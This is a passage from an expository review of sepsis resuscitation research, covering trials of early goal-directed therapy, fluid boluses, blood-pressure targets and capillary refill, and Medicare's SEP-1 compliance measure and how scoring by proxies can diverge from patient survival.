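Researchers have since tried methylene blue, which acts at a later step in the same pathway. In a trial of 91 patients it shortened the time on vasopressors, though *Vasopressor Therapy* advises against using it outside trials until someone shows a clear benefit. That seems sensible, because coming off vasopressors sooner doesn't guarantee better survival. Kamath, Hammad Altaq and Abdo (2023), in *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*, describe an Italian trial that added albumin, a blood protein, to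 ordinary fluid. The albumin patients had slightly better circulation readings and needed vasopressors for less time, but they did not survive more often. A later subgroup analysis found fewer deaths among those with septic shock, but the researchers had not planned it in advance.

### Early goal-directed therapy

Early goal-directed therapy (EGDT), a protocol with several targets, succeeded soon after 546C88 failed. A 1995 multicentre trial had found no survival benefit from raising critically ill patients' cardiac output above normal or restoring the oxygen level of their venous blood. Rivers and colleagues, who developed EGDT, reasoned that such treatment might work if it began sooner, in the emergency department.

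*Early goal-directed resuscitation of patients with septic shock* (Gupta, Hartigan and colleagues, 2015) describes the protocol's steps, which fill the first six hours. A doctor threads a catheter into a large vein near the heart and gives fluid until the central venous pressure reaches 8 to 12 mmHg, a range meant to show that the heart has enough blood to pump. If mean arterial pressure is still below 65 mmHg, the patient gets a vasopressor. The doctor then checks central venous oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin still carrying oxygen when blood returns to the heart. A value below 70% suggests that the tissues are extracting more oxygen than usual because too little is reaching them. The patient then gets red cells until they make up at least 30% of blood volume, and if cardiac output remains low, a drug to strengthen the heartbeat.

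In 2001, Rivers and colleagues published a trial of early goal-directed therapy (EGDT) in 263 patients at one hospital in Detroit. In the EGDT group, 30.5% died in hospital, compared with 46.5% under standard treatment. Few intensive care treatments had shown a gain that large, and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign included EGDT in its first guidelines in 2004. Dozens of later studies also reported better outcomes, although most were not randomised. Singer (2019), in *Sepsis*, quotes campaign leaders who called the science behind such treatment bundles "so well-established" that hospitals should treat them as accepted practice.

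Three much larger trials then tested EGDT against usual care, in the United States (ProCESS), Australia and New Zealand (ARISE) and England (ProMISe). Gupta and colleagues put the results side by side:

| Trial | Hospitals | Patients | Fluid in first six hours, EGDT group | Deaths, EGDT | Deaths, usual care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivers | 1 | 263 | 4.9 L | 44.3% at 60 days | 56.9% |
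| ProCESS | 31 | 1,341 | 2.8 L | 21.0% at 60 days | 18.9% |
| ARISE | 51 | 1,591 | 2.5 L | 18.6% at 90 days | 18.8% |
| ProMISe | 56 | 1,251 | 2.2 L | 29.5% at 90 days | 29.2% |

Each of the later trials was large enough to detect a difference in mortality of 6 to 8 percentage points, about half of what Rivers and colleagues had found. Patients under the protocol were more likely to receive vasopressors, transfusions and drugs to strengthen the heart, but they were no more likely to survive. A 2017 pooled analysis of individual patient data also found no survival benefit. In ProMISe, EGDT patients also had higher organ failure scores at six hours and stayed longer in intensive care. Their greater use of vasopressors may explain some of the difference in scores, if the scoring counted vasopressors as the SOFA score does.

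### Why the benefit disappeared

One explanation is that the venous targets never mattered. Central venous pressure is a poor guide to whether a patient will respond to fluid, and Gupta and colleagues note that the catheter used to measure it can cause complications such as a collapsed lung or an infection in more than 15% of patients. Liberal transfusion looks unnecessary too. In a Scandinavian trial of 998 patients with sepsis, those who got blood only when their haemoglobin fell to 7 g per decilitre died no more often than those who got it at 9, and received half as much blood. If so, the gain in Detroit came from something else in the package, or partly from luck in a small trial.

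The other explanation is that usual care had come to include whatever was useful in EGDT. By the time of the later trials, patients in both groups had received antibiotics and fluid before researchers assigned their treatment. In ARISE the median time to antibiotics was 70 minutes with EGDT and 67 without it. Kamath and colleagues credit EGDT and the sepsis campaign with some of this improvement, because they made emergency departments look for sepsis and treat it quickly. *Recognizing and managing sepsis*, which presents the ProCESS investigators' view, similarly argues that how doctors gave fluids and vasopressors made no difference as long as they gave them early and alongside antibiotics.

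The Detroit patients may also have been different. They came from a poor community, and many reached treatment late. Gupta and colleagues point out that the sickest patients in ARISE did no better with EGDT, but there were only 69 of them, so this is weak evidence.

ARISE makes the simplest form of the "absorbed" explanation harder to accept. Hospitals in Australia and New Zealand had mostly not adopted EGDT. They gave less fluid than the guideline recommended and started vasopressors sooner, yet 81% of their usual-care patients were alive at 90 days. They evidently didn't need the venous targets to get good results. The two explanations are compatible if early recognition and antibiotics produced most of the benefit in Detroit and adjusting treatment to venous readings added little. The later trials support only the claim about venous readings, because none of them withheld early treatment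 from anyone. They also provide little evidence about the MAP target, since doctors in the usual-care groups gave vasopressors for low pressure as well.

### Two African trials in which early signs improved and deaths rose

EGDT did no measurable harm to survival in rich countries, but the results were worse when researchers tested rapid fluid treatment in hospitals without ventilators. FEAST (Fluid Expansion as Supportive Therapy), published in 2011, enrolled children in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda who had a severe feverish illness and signs of poor circulation, such as cold legs, a weak pulse or skin slow to regain its colour after pressing. The main comparison covered 3,141 children without severely low blood pressure, more than half of whom had malaria. Two thirds got a bolus (a large volume of fluid given fast) of albumin or saline, and the rest got only a slow maintenance drip.

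*Management of severe paediatric malaria in resource-limited settings* reports that 10.6% of the albumin group and 10.5% of the saline group died within 48 hours, compared with 7.3% of the children who got no bolus. The monitoring committee stopped the trial before it reached its planned 3,600 children.

Maitland, George and colleagues (2013) report in *Exploring mechanisms of excess mortality with early fluid resuscitation* that signs of shock had cleared after one hour in 43% of children who got a fluid bolus and 32% of those who didn't. At that point, the treatment seemed to be working as doctors expected. But after the first hour, children who got a bolus were more likely to die than those who didn't, whether their shock had cleared (about twice the risk, though this could be chance) or not (about 1.7 times the risk).

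Those two comparisons can mislead, because the bolus changed which children were in each group. Suppose 32 children in 100 recover within the hour with or without a bolus and have a 2% risk of death, 11 recover only with a bolus and have a 5% risk, and 57 don't recover either way and have a 10% risk. If the bolus clears the signs of shock in those 11 without changing anyone's risk of death, mortality rises from 2% to 2.8% among the children who recover and from 9.2% to 10% among the rest, although the total number of deaths stays the same. This effect could account for some of the excess mortality in each of Maitland and colleagues' groups, but not for the overall excess of 3.3 percentage points, which comes from comparing all the children who were randomised.

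Most of the extra deaths came from circulatory collapse, which killed 4.6% of children given a bolus and 2.6% of those given none. Maitland and colleagues had expected the cause to be fluid in the lungs or swelling of the brain. *Medicine for global health* mentions one possible mechanism, that a sudden return of blood flow injures tissue that has gone without it. *Mortality risk over time after early fluid resuscitation in African children* still describes the mechanism as unclear.

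*Causes of death after fluid bolus resuscitation* recounts that critics also asked whether FEAST applies to hospitals with ventilators, vasopressors and close monitoring. Some suspected that the many children with malaria and severe anaemia accounted for the result, but Maitland and colleagues found excess deaths at every level of anaemia and in every clinical presentation. No one knows whether a ventilator or a vasopressor would have saved these children. In 2025, George and Maitland observed in *Fluid Resuscitation in Pediatric Cerebral Malaria* that boluses are still the standard emergency treatment for shock worldwide.

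The second African trial tested a whole protocol in adults. *Effect of an Early Resuscitation Protocol on In-hospital Mortality* (Andrews, Semler and colleagues, 2017) compared early fluids, vasopressors and blood transfusion with usual care in 212 patients at a large referral hospital in Zambia. All had sepsis and low blood pressure. About 90% had HIV, many were malnourished, and almost none had access to a ventilator.

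JournalFeed's *Better Sepsis Care in Resource-Limited Settings* reports that patients under the protocol got 3.5 litres of fluid in six hours, compared with 2 litres in usual care, and that 14.2% of them received dopamine, a vasopressor, compared with 1.9%. Their lactate fell faster, but 48% died in hospital, compared with 33% under usual care, or about one extra death for every seven patients treated. They also developed fast breathing and low blood oxygen more often, which suggests that fluid had reached their lungs.

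In both trials, a treatment improved a sign that doctors use to judge progress, but more patients died. Because the researchers assigned treatment at random, it is reasonable to conclude that the treatment caused the deaths, at least in those hospitals and for patients like these. It is harder to show that the target was at fault, because the Zambian protocol combined fluid, vasopressors and blood, and any of them could have caused the harm. Clearing lactate some other way, such as with faster antibiotics, might have helped the same patients. To test a target, researchers have to assign the target itself at random, as they did in later trials of higher and lower MAP.

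### More fluid or earlier vasopressors

Fluid and vasopressors can each raise a patient's blood pressure to 65 mmHg, and doctors have long argued about which to rely on. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in the ARISE FLUIDS trial, reported in *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*. They enrolled 1,000 adults at 51 hospitals in three countries and analysed 963. Each patient had a lactate above 2 mmol per litre and still had low blood pressure after at least a litre of fluid.

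In the vasopressor group, doctors stopped giving fluid for low pressure, started a vasopressor at once, and allowed small boluses only for specific reasons such as a rising lactate. In the fluids group, they gave as much as another litre, then more if needed, and added a vasopressor later. The doctor chose the MAP target in both groups. Over the next six hours, the vasopressor group received a median of 0.5 litres of fluid and the fluids group 1.5. The vasopressor group started vasopressors about an hour earlier, and 86.5% of its patients got one, compared with 67.6% of the fluids group.

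The main outcome was days alive and out of hospital over the next 90, with zero for anyone who died. The median was 76 days in both groups. By day 90, 16.4% of patients given early vasopressors had died, compared with 14.4% of those given more fluid. This difference could easily be chance, and the data are compatible with anything from 15% fewer deaths with early vasopressors to 54% more. Doctors recorded fluid in the lungs in 5.0% of the fluids group and 0.6% of the vasopressor group, but they knew which treatment each patient had and may have looked harder for it after giving a lot of fluid. A similar US trial, *Early restrictive or liberal fluid management* (2023), also found no significant difference in mortality.

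Physiological readings followed much the same course in both groups of ARISE FLUIDS, and the two ways of reaching a similar blood pressure led to similar outcomes on average. The way the pressure was raised mattered a great deal with 546C88, perhaps because ARISE FLUIDS, by contrast, compared two moderate versions of ordinary care. Its patients had already received about 1.5 litres of fluid when they joined, and doctors in either group could give the other treatment if a patient seemed to need it.

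### Protocols and individual judgement

Singer, an intensive care researcher at University College London, cites EGDT and both African trials in a broader argument that patients with sepsis differ too much in underlying health and response to drugs for one rigid protocol to suit them all. A fixed 30 mL of fluid per kilogram, for example, gives too little to some and too much to others. In a reanalysis of an earlier vasopressor trial, after adjustment for severity, the quarter of patients who had retained the least fluid after 12 hours died at a little over half the rate of the quarter who had retained the most. Singer accepts that adjustment can't remove all the confounding. He also points out that in various studies only 57 to 80% of patients treated for suspected sepsis, or admitted with septic shock, had definite or probable sepsis. Starting a protocol on suspicion therefore means treating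 many people who don't have the disease.

ProCESS tested part of this argument directly. It compared EGDT, usual care and a simpler protocol without continuous venous monitoring. Mortality at 60 days was between 18 and 21% in all three groups. The trial should have detected a large average harm or benefit from following a protocol instead of doctors' own judgement, but it could have missed a smaller effect in either direction.

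Critical Care Reviews' *Faith evidence and the stars* argues that the long run of trials without a benefit is evidence against "uniform resuscitation", because different patients need different treatment. The results don't establish this, since an average effect of zero is as consistent with a treatment that makes little difference to anyone as with one that helps some patients and harms others. Showing that tailored treatment is better would require testing it in a trial.

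Singer concedes that protocols provide a useful framework where basic expertise is lacking. His example is a standard course in trauma care, which a surgeon founded after his children were injured in a plane crash in rural Nebraska in 1976 and he found their treatment disorganised. *The Impact of EGDT on Sepsis Mortality* makes the same case for sepsis. At a hospital in Lebanon, mortality was lower among 145 patients treated under an EGDT-based protocol than among 145 controls, and the study suggests that the gains may be larger where resources are limited. Patients were not randomly assigned, however, so other changes at the hospital could explain some of the difference. A hospital in Ethiopia saw no improvement after it introduced a protocol adapted to local conditions. *Effect of a tailored sepsis treatment protocol on patient outcomes* notes that essential supplies were available only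 intermittently, and that new trainees often started work without a proper introduction to the protocol.

The Zambian trial is the hardest case for this defence of protocols, because the hospital had few resources and the protocol increased deaths. A protocol can help where expertise is short by prompting an inexperienced doctor to look for an infection and start antibiotics, which requires little beyond the drugs themselves. But giving 3.5 litres of fluid in six hours also requires equipment, because some patients will then need a ventilator.

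## Randomised trials that compared one target with another

When a drug or a whole protocol harms patients, the cause may be the target or the way doctors reached it. Several later trials addressed this by randomly assigning the MAP target itself and leaving most other treatment to the doctors. Earlier support for a target of 65 mmHg came from observational data and, according to Kato and Pinsky, from two small prospective studies in which higher targets brought no benefit.

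### Three trials of higher and lower pressure

SEPSISPAM, a French trial of 776 adults with septic shock, compared a blood-pressure target of 80 to 85 mmHg with one of 65 to 70. Doctors kept to the assigned target for up to five days, or until the patient no longer needed vasopressors. *High versus low blood-pressure target in patients with septic shock* (2014) reports that 36.6% of the high-target group and 34.0% of the low-target group died within 28 days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Meeting the higher target took more norepinephrine, with a median first-day dose of 0.58 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.45 in the low-target group, according to Critical Care Reviews. New atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, occurred in 6.7% of the high-target group and 2.8% of the low-target group. About a third of the patients in each group had dialysis in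 the first week.

British researchers then tested a lower target in the 65 trial, published in 2020. It enrolled 2,600 patients aged 65 or more who were on vasopressors because their blood vessels had widened. Nearly half had septic shock. One group had a target of 60 to 65 mmHg, and the other received usual care, with the target chosen by their doctors. The median total vasopressor dose, converted to norepinephrine, was 17.7 mg with the low target and 26.4 mg with usual care. *Association between different MAP levels and 30-day mortality in sepsis patients* reports that 41.0% of the low-target group and 43.8% of the usual-care group had died by day 90. The data are compatible with a range from about seven fewer deaths per 100 patients with the low target to one more. After a planned adjustment for differences between the groups at the start, the odds of death were 18% lower with the low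 target, a statistically significant difference. Serious adverse events were about equally common, and the groups did not differ in days on dialysis.

OPTPRESS tested the two SEPSISPAM targets again, in 518 Japanese patients aged 65 or more. *Efficacy of targeting high mean arterial pressure for older patients* (Endo, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol meant to limit norepinephrine by adding vasopressin early. By day 90, 39.3% of the high-target group had died, compared with 28.6% of the control group, or about one extra death for every nine patients treated to the high target. Over the first three days, the high-target group received 15.6 mg of norepinephrine, against 9.6 mg in the control group, and almost three times as much vasopressin.

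| Trial and target (mmHg) | Pressure reached (mmHg) | Time on vasopressors | Deaths by day 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEPSISPAM, 80–85 | Mostly 85–90 | Mean 4.7 days | 43.8% |
| SEPSISPAM, 65–70 | Mostly 70–75 | Mean 3.7 days | 42.3% |
| 65 trial, usual care | Mean 72.6 | Median 38 hours | 43.8% |
| 65 trial, 60–65 | Mean 66.7 | Median 33 hours | 41.0% |
| OPTPRESS, 80–85 | Most at target by 8 hours | Median 65 hours | 39.3% |
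| OPTPRESS, 65–70 | Most at target by 4 hours, then above it | Median 42 hours | 28.6% |

The cause of the extra deaths in OPTPRESS is unclear. Irregular heartbeats, loss of blood supply to tissues and serious bleeding were all slightly more common with the high target, but each difference could be due to chance, and deaths from lost blood supply were no more common. Doctors, who knew which target each patient had, attributed the extra deaths to sepsis itself. Endo and colleagues mention laboratory evidence that norepinephrine can suppress the immune system and help bacteria grow.

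In OPTPRESS, the high-target group averaged 18 of the first 28 days free of dialysis, compared with 20 in the control group. This is weaker evidence of kidney harm than it appears, because the extra deaths in the high-target group can account for the whole difference. The researchers counted anyone who died within 28 days as having had no dialysis-free days. Dividing each average by the share of patients still alive at day 28 gives about 26 days for survivors in both groups.

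Age may help explain why the same two targets gave such different results in France and Japan, since the Japanese patients were all 65 or older, with a median age of 78. Singer and Vincent (2026), in *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?*, suspect that the extra vasopressin contributed. Chance probably did too. The monitoring committee stopped OPTPRESS early, and Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Septic shock in the era of precision medicine*, warn that early stopping can exaggerate an effect. This is less of a concern here than usual, because the committee's analysis covered only the first 300 patients and hospitals had enrolled more than 200 others by the time it was ready.

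Pooled results suggest that higher targets do modest harm. In *Blood Pressure Targets for Adults with Vasodilatory Shock*, Angriman, Momenzade and colleagues (2025) combined patient records from SEPSISPAM, the 65 trial and a small North American pilot. They estimated, with low certainty, that lower targets cut the risk of death by 7%, with a range from a 24% reduction to a 7% increase. A later meta-analysis that added OPTPRESS found that higher targets raised the risk of death within 28 days by about 10%, with a range of 1 to 19%, according to ReachMD's *Reevaluating Mean Arterial Pressure Targets in Vasodilatory Shock* (2025).

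*Heterogeneity in the response to a high vs low mean arterial pressure* (2025), a reanalysis of SEPSISPAM, suggests where such harm might arise. It divides the high target's effect on deaths into parts that acted through later events, such as the norepinephrine dose, and a remainder. The part that acted through high norepinephrine doses corresponded to 2.7 extra deaths per 100 patients, and the part that acted through skin that was still mottled after a day corresponded to 1.2. The remainder could have been due to chance. These estimates are less certain than the trial's main result because the trial did not randomise the dose. But they fit the idea that the harm from reaching a target pressure depends on how much drug it takes.

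### Patients with long-standing high blood pressure

Doctors have had good reason to think that patients with chronic hypertension need a higher blood pressure than others. *From Protocols to Phenotypes* explains that years of high blood pressure can shift the autoregulation range upwards, so the brain and kidneys may start to lose blood flow at a pressure that would be adequate for other people. The SEPSISPAM researchers therefore randomised patients with and without chronic hypertension separately.

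Among the 340 patients with hypertension, 31.7% of those with the high target had dialysis in the first week, compared with 42.2% of those with the low target. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, doubled in 38.9% of the high-target group and 52.0% of the low-target group. The Bottom Line's *SEPSISPAM* points out that the trial had set thresholds for starting dialysis, so doctors' preferences are less likely to have produced the result. Its reviewer decided to use a higher target for these patients from then on. *Optimizing mean arterial pressure in septic shock*, a review published the following year, suggested that 75 to 85 mmHg might be preferable for them.

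Subtracting these patients from the trial's totals shows the opposite pattern in patients without hypertension, with about 35% of the high-target group having dialysis, compared with 31% of the low-target group. If the benefit for patients with hypertension is real, the high target may have been slightly worse for the kidneys of those without it. Fewer patients with hypertension had dialysis with the high target, but they died about as often with either target.

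The later trials count against a higher target for patients with chronic hypertension. In the 65 trial, these patients survived more often with the lower target, the opposite of what the theory predicts, though Smith, reviewing the trial, notes that this may have been chance because the researchers tested several subgroups. In OPTPRESS, where just over half the patients had known hypertension, Endo and colleagues saw no benefit from the high target in that subgroup for any outcome, including kidney outcomes. They concede that emergency records sometimes had patients' history wrong, which would make a real difference harder to detect. Angriman and colleagues also found no subgroup that did better with a higher target.

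Some people with hypertension may still get a kidney benefit, but the evidence for this comes mostly from one subgroup of one trial. The Edinburgh consultants whom MacKay and colleagues interviewed had more support from physiology than from trials for favouring a higher target.

### Why patients end up above the target

In all three trials, patients assigned the lower target usually had pressures above its range. Clinicians call this overshoot, and it is also common outside trials. Critical Care Reviews' *65 trial* describes observational studies in which pressures were routinely higher than the nominal target. Almost all patients entering the 65 trial were already on vasopressors, and their pressures averaged 70 to 71 mmHg just before randomisation. Patients on vasopressors in Edinburgh had higher pressures, at about 78 mmHg.

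Some overshoot follows from the wording of the target, because keeping readings above a floor in practice means keeping the average some way above it. Suppose a patient's pressure varies around its average with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg. If a nurse holds the average at exactly 65, half of all readings will be below 65, and each will look like a failure to anyone who reads "at least 65" on the chart. To keep 95% of readings at 65 or above, the average has to be about 73, which is close to the 72.6 mmHg that *The surviving sepsis campaign* gives for usual care in the 65 trial.

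Habit probably adds to this. Alarms often sound only for low readings, so nurses have more reason to raise a dose promptly than to lower it. To correct this imbalance, the 65 trial's organisers put reminders on the infusion pumps and in patients' notes, and set alarms for high pressure. They also counted it as a deviation if staff left the dose unchanged while the pressure stayed above 65 mmHg for three hours. The low-target group still averaged 66.7 mmHg, just above its range.

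A high reading can be a sign of recovery rather than too much drug. Endo and colleagues attribute most of the excess in their control group to recovery, since more than half of those patients were off vasopressors after 42 hours. A pressure of 80 is a good sign in a patient who needs no drug, but in one on a steady infusion of norepinephrine it suggests that the dose could come down. An audit of overshoot therefore has to record the dose as well as the pressure.

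Singer and Vincent think the problem undermines all three trials. They argue that bedside staff failed to follow the protocol in most patients, and that the two groups' pressures in the 65 trial and OPTPRESS overlapped so much that the data are uninterpretable. This is a fair warning about the trials that found no difference, because overlap makes a real effect harder to detect. It is less convincing against OPTPRESS, because overlap would normally hide an excess of deaths rather than create one.

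Sorting patients by the pressure they reached would not solve the problem, because it would bring back the confounding that randomisation removes. Endo and colleagues note that some patients stayed below target despite high doses because they were so ill. The trials measure the effect of telling a hospital unit to aim for a given pressure. That is the right effect to measure for a guideline, but it may not be the same for a machine that holds patients much closer to that pressure than nurses do.

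### Steering by the colour of a fingertip

Two other trials tested capillary refill time, a more direct sign of blood flow than blood pressure. To measure it, a doctor presses a glass slide against a fingertip until the skin turns white, holds it there for ten seconds, and times how long the colour takes to return. More than three seconds is slow. The skin is among the first places to lose blood flow in shock, so this test might distinguish two patients who both have a MAP of 68 mmHg but very different blood flow.

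Hernández and colleagues published the first trial, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, in 2019. It enrolled 424 patients with septic shock in five South American countries. For eight hours, doctors aimed for normal capillary refill in one group, checking it every half hour. In the other group, they aimed for a normal lactate or a fall of at least 20% every two hours. Both groups followed the same sequence of treatments and had a MAP target of at least 65 mmHg. By day 28, 34.9% of the capillary refill group had died, compared with 43.4% of the lactate group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The capillary refill group also received about 400 mL less fluid during the eight hours and had less organ failure on the third day, with an average SOFA score of 5.6 compared with 6.6.

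Part of the advantage may come from lactate being a poor guide, since a doctor who treats until it is normal may give fluid the patient doesn't need. SCCM now advises against continuing fluids until lactate returns to normal.

ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, published in 2025, compared usual care with a six-hour treatment plan based on capillary refill, a sign of blood flow measured by how quickly a fingertip regains its colour. The analysis covered 1,467 patients in 19 countries. If refill was slow, doctors used other blood-pressure readings and an ultrasound scan of the heart to decide between fluid, more norepinephrine and a drug to strengthen the heartbeat. In patients with chronic hypertension, they could raise MAP to 80 to 85 mmHg for an hour and keep it there only if refill became faster.

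The main outcome combined three results in order of importance. The researchers compared each patient in one group with patients in the other, first on death, then on time spent on vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis, and finally on time in hospital, moving to the next result only if the patients tied on the previous one. Patients in the capillary refill group did better in 48.9% of comparisons and worse in 42.1%, a statistically significant ratio of 1.16. Most of the advantage came from less time on organ support. Mortality at 28 days was almost the same, at 26.5% in the capillary refill group and 26.6% with usual care.

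The proxy closer to blood flow therefore did somewhat better on recovery, but not clearly on survival. Less time on a ventilator is a benefit in itself, but it depends partly on when doctors decide to stop support, and they knew which group each patient was in. The second trial also combined the fingertip test with ultrasound and other steps, so the effect of the test alone is unknown. Capillary refill would have weaknesses as a target too, since warming a patient's hand can speed it up without helping the kidneys.

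### What the 2026 guideline recommends

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2026 guideline strongly recommends an initial target of 65 mmHg for adults with septic shock, based on moderate-certainty evidence. For patients aged 65 or more, it "suggests" a range of 60 to 65 mmHg, a weaker recommendation that leaves more to the doctor and is based on low-certainty evidence. It also suggests using capillary refill alongside other signs of blood flow, again with low certainty.

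The 2021 edition already recommended 65 mmHg over higher targets and suggested capillary refill. The separate range for older patients is new, and ESICM's *The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines have just been released* (2026) lists it among the notable additions. The advice to stay within about 5 mmHg of the target is also new, and it gives staff a reason to reduce the dose when the pressure overshoots. In 2012 the campaign advised a higher target for older patients and those with chronic hypertension, but it now suggests a lower one for older patients.

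Low certainty seems the right rating for the new range of 60 to 65 mmHg. OPTPRESS is evidence against a target of 80 to 85 in older people, but its control group had a target of 65 to 70, so it provides little evidence about targets below 65. The main support for 60 to 65 comes from the 65 trial, in which the difference in deaths was not significant before adjustment, about half the patients did not have septic shock, and the average pressure was above the range the guideline now suggests.

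### Pressures that no trial has tested

None of these trials assigned anyone to a pressure that doctors would consider dangerous. TheNNT's *Higher Versus Lower Mean Arterial Blood Pressure Targets in Vasodilatory Shock* reports that the lower targets in the four pooled trials were 60 to 70 mmHg, and the higher ones ranged from about 72 (usual care) to 85. If organs can keep their blood flow steady above roughly 60 mmHg, most of these patients were in the range where extra pressure makes little difference to flow. Similar death rates at 67 and 73 are not evidence that 50 would be safe, and Wieruszewski and Jozwiak warn that critically low pressure can cause irreversible organ damage and death.

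Observational data also suggest that low pressure matters, although we cannot tell from them how much. In *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality*, Yokoyama, Hayasaka and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the OPTPRESS records and found more deaths among patients whose pressure had been low for longer in the first day. They found this association with cut-offs for low pressure from 65 to 80 mmHg. But it is at least partly because those patients were sicker to begin with. The 18 patients who never reached their target all died, and they had started with a median MAP of 48 mmHg and about twice the typical lactate.

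A program usually needs an exact target, whereas a protocol can leave room for judgement around 65, and the trials cannot show whether 62, 65 or 68 mmHg would be best. In the 65 trial, blood pressure differed by about 6 mmHg between the groups and mortality by 2.8 percentage points, which was too small a difference to be statistically significant with nearly 2,500 patients. If the effect is real and proportional to the difference in pressure, a 3 mmHg difference would change mortality by about 1.4 points. A trial would need nearly 40,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.

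## Hospital performance measures and what changed when compliance was counted

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, grades hospitals on how they treat sepsis, whereas hospitals in the trials of higher and lower blood pressure were not graded on whether their patients reached the target. Since October 2015, hospitals have had to report their compliance with Medicare's sepsis measure, SEP-1, and their scores now affect what Medicare pays them. The score counts treatments given on time, so it is a less direct indicator of survival than blood pressure is.

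### What SEP-1 requires

Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, summarise the rules. The clock starts at "time zero", the moment when a patient's record contains, within a six-hour window, a suspected infection, at least two signs of inflammation (such as fever or a fast heartbeat) and a failing organ. The steps that follow depend on how ill the patient is:

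| Step | Patients who need it | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure lactate | All | 3 hours |
| Take blood cultures | All | 3 hours |
| Give antibiotics | All | 3 hours |
| Give 30 mL of fluid per kilogram | Low blood pressure, or lactate of 4 or more | 3 hours |
| Measure lactate again | First lactate above 2 | 6 hours |
| Start a vasopressor | Septic shock, pressure still low after fluid | 6 hours |
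| Re-examine the circulation and record it | Septic shock | 6 hours |

Medicare's specification counts a MAP below 65 mmHg, or an upper (systolic) reading below 90, as low, and this triggers the vasopressor step. Staff get credit for starting the vasopressor, whatever pressure the patient then reaches. They meet the requirement whether the patient's MAP stays at 58 on norepinephrine or rises to 95.

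Scoring is all-or-nothing. If staff complete each step 90% of the time, and misses are independent, a patient who needs five steps passes 59% of the time and one who needs all seven passes 48% of the time. The sickest patients need the most steps, so they are the least likely to pass. A missed repeat lactate counts as much as missed antibiotics, and once staff have missed one deadline, completing the other steps does not improve the score. Rhee and colleagues studied 590 patients at four teaching hospitals, and 57% passed. Among those who failed, the most common reason was too little fluid (31%), followed by no repeat lactate (20%) and late antibiotics (16%).

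*The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which the staff who review records for SEP-1 disagreed about the starting time, called time zero, in almost two thirds of cases. If a reviewer places time zero an hour later, antibiotics that would have counted as late can count as on time.

At first, hospitals lost money only if they failed to report. In August 2023 Medicare announced that it would add SEP-1 to its Value-Based Purchasing programme, which pays by performance. According to HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary by an association of hospital finance managers, the programme withholds 2% of hospitals' base payments, about $1.9 billion for fiscal 2027, and redistributes it among 2,448 hospitals based on their scores. SEP-1 remains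 in the programme through fiscal 2032.

The Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024) lists an achievement threshold of 61.8% compliance with SEP-1 and a benchmark for top performance of 86.1% for payments from October 2026 to September 2027. SEP-1 and five infection measures together make up a quarter of a hospital's total score, so SEP-1 accounts for about 4% if the six count equally. The direct financial stake is small for most hospitals, but Medicare also publishes the results, and a poor score may hurt a hospital's reputation more than its finances.

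### Before and after 2015

To evaluate a national policy that started everywhere at once, researchers usually project the earlier trend forward and look for a departure from it. Barbash, Davis and colleagues (2021) did this in *Treatment Patterns and Clinical Outcomes After the Introduction of the Medicare Sepsis Performance Measure*, using about 54,000 hospital visits for sepsis at 11 hospitals in one Pennsylvania health system. Two years after SEP-1 began, the share of patients with a lactate measurement within three hours was 23.7 percentage points above the projection. The share given timely antibiotics was 4.7 points above the projection, and the share given the full dose of fluid was 3.4 points above. Mortality was 4.0%, compared with a projected 3.9%.

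The largest change was in lactate testing, the step that is easiest to carry out and least likely to help by itself. The test takes a blood sample and an order, which a computer can add automatically, but it does not treat the patient. Physician's Weekly quotes Barbash and colleagues as concluding that the effect was "modest and largely limited" to the items with only an indirect effect on outcomes.

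Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, found much the same in a more varied group of 114 hospitals with 117,510 patients. They identified suspected sepsis from blood culture orders, vital signs and laboratory results instead of diagnosis codes, because doctors' readiness to write "sepsis" had changed over the period. They also left lactate out of the definition, since a hospital that tests more people will find more high values. Lactate testing rose from 55% of patients in late 2013 to 77% in late 2017. It jumped when SEP-1 began, but the jump was statistically significant only in a model that assumed the underlying trend had stayed the same. Use of one group of broad-spectrum antibiotics rose from 30% before SEP-1 to 40% after it, but it was already rising and SEP-1 did not change the trend. The data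 on fluids were too unreliable to analyse.

Rhee and colleagues counted deaths in hospital together with discharges to hospice, which provides care for dying patients. The combined figure was 20.3% before SEP-1 and 20.4% after. Deaths in hospital alone fell from 14.0% to 13.2%, while discharges to hospice rose from 6.3% to 7.2%. A hospital judged only on deaths in hospital would have appeared to improve, although the combined figure had barely changed. Mortality can therefore be a proxy too, when it excludes patients who die after discharge.

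These studies are good at detecting changes in what staff do, because such changes are large and quick, but they are much worse at detecting changes in deaths. Suppose giving antibiotics within three hours instead of later prevents five deaths in every 100 patients. The increase Barbash and colleagues measured would then have prevented about 0.2 deaths per 100 patients, but their estimate is compatible with anything from 0.9 fewer deaths to 1.1 more. The study could easily have missed a benefit of that size, or a similar harm from too much fluid. 2 Minute Medicine's *Sepsis performance measure implementation not associated with clinical outcomes improvement* also notes that the Pennsylvania study had no control group, so it relied on the assumption that earlier trends would have continued.

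Both datasets end in 2017. Medicare first published hospitals' SEP-1 results in July 2018 and years later began scoring them for payment, so neither study tested the stronger incentives that hospitals face today.

### Patients who get the full bundle

Much of the evidence for SEP-1 comes from comparing patients who received every step with patients who didn't. *The impact of compliance with 6-hour and 24-hour sepsis bundles* (Gao, Melody and colleagues, 2005), an early and influential example, followed 101 patients at two English hospitals. The bundle was an ancestor of SEP-1 and called for a vasopressor or a blood transfusion if MAP was below 65 after fluids. Of the patients who got every step within six hours, 23% died in hospital, compared with 49% of the others.

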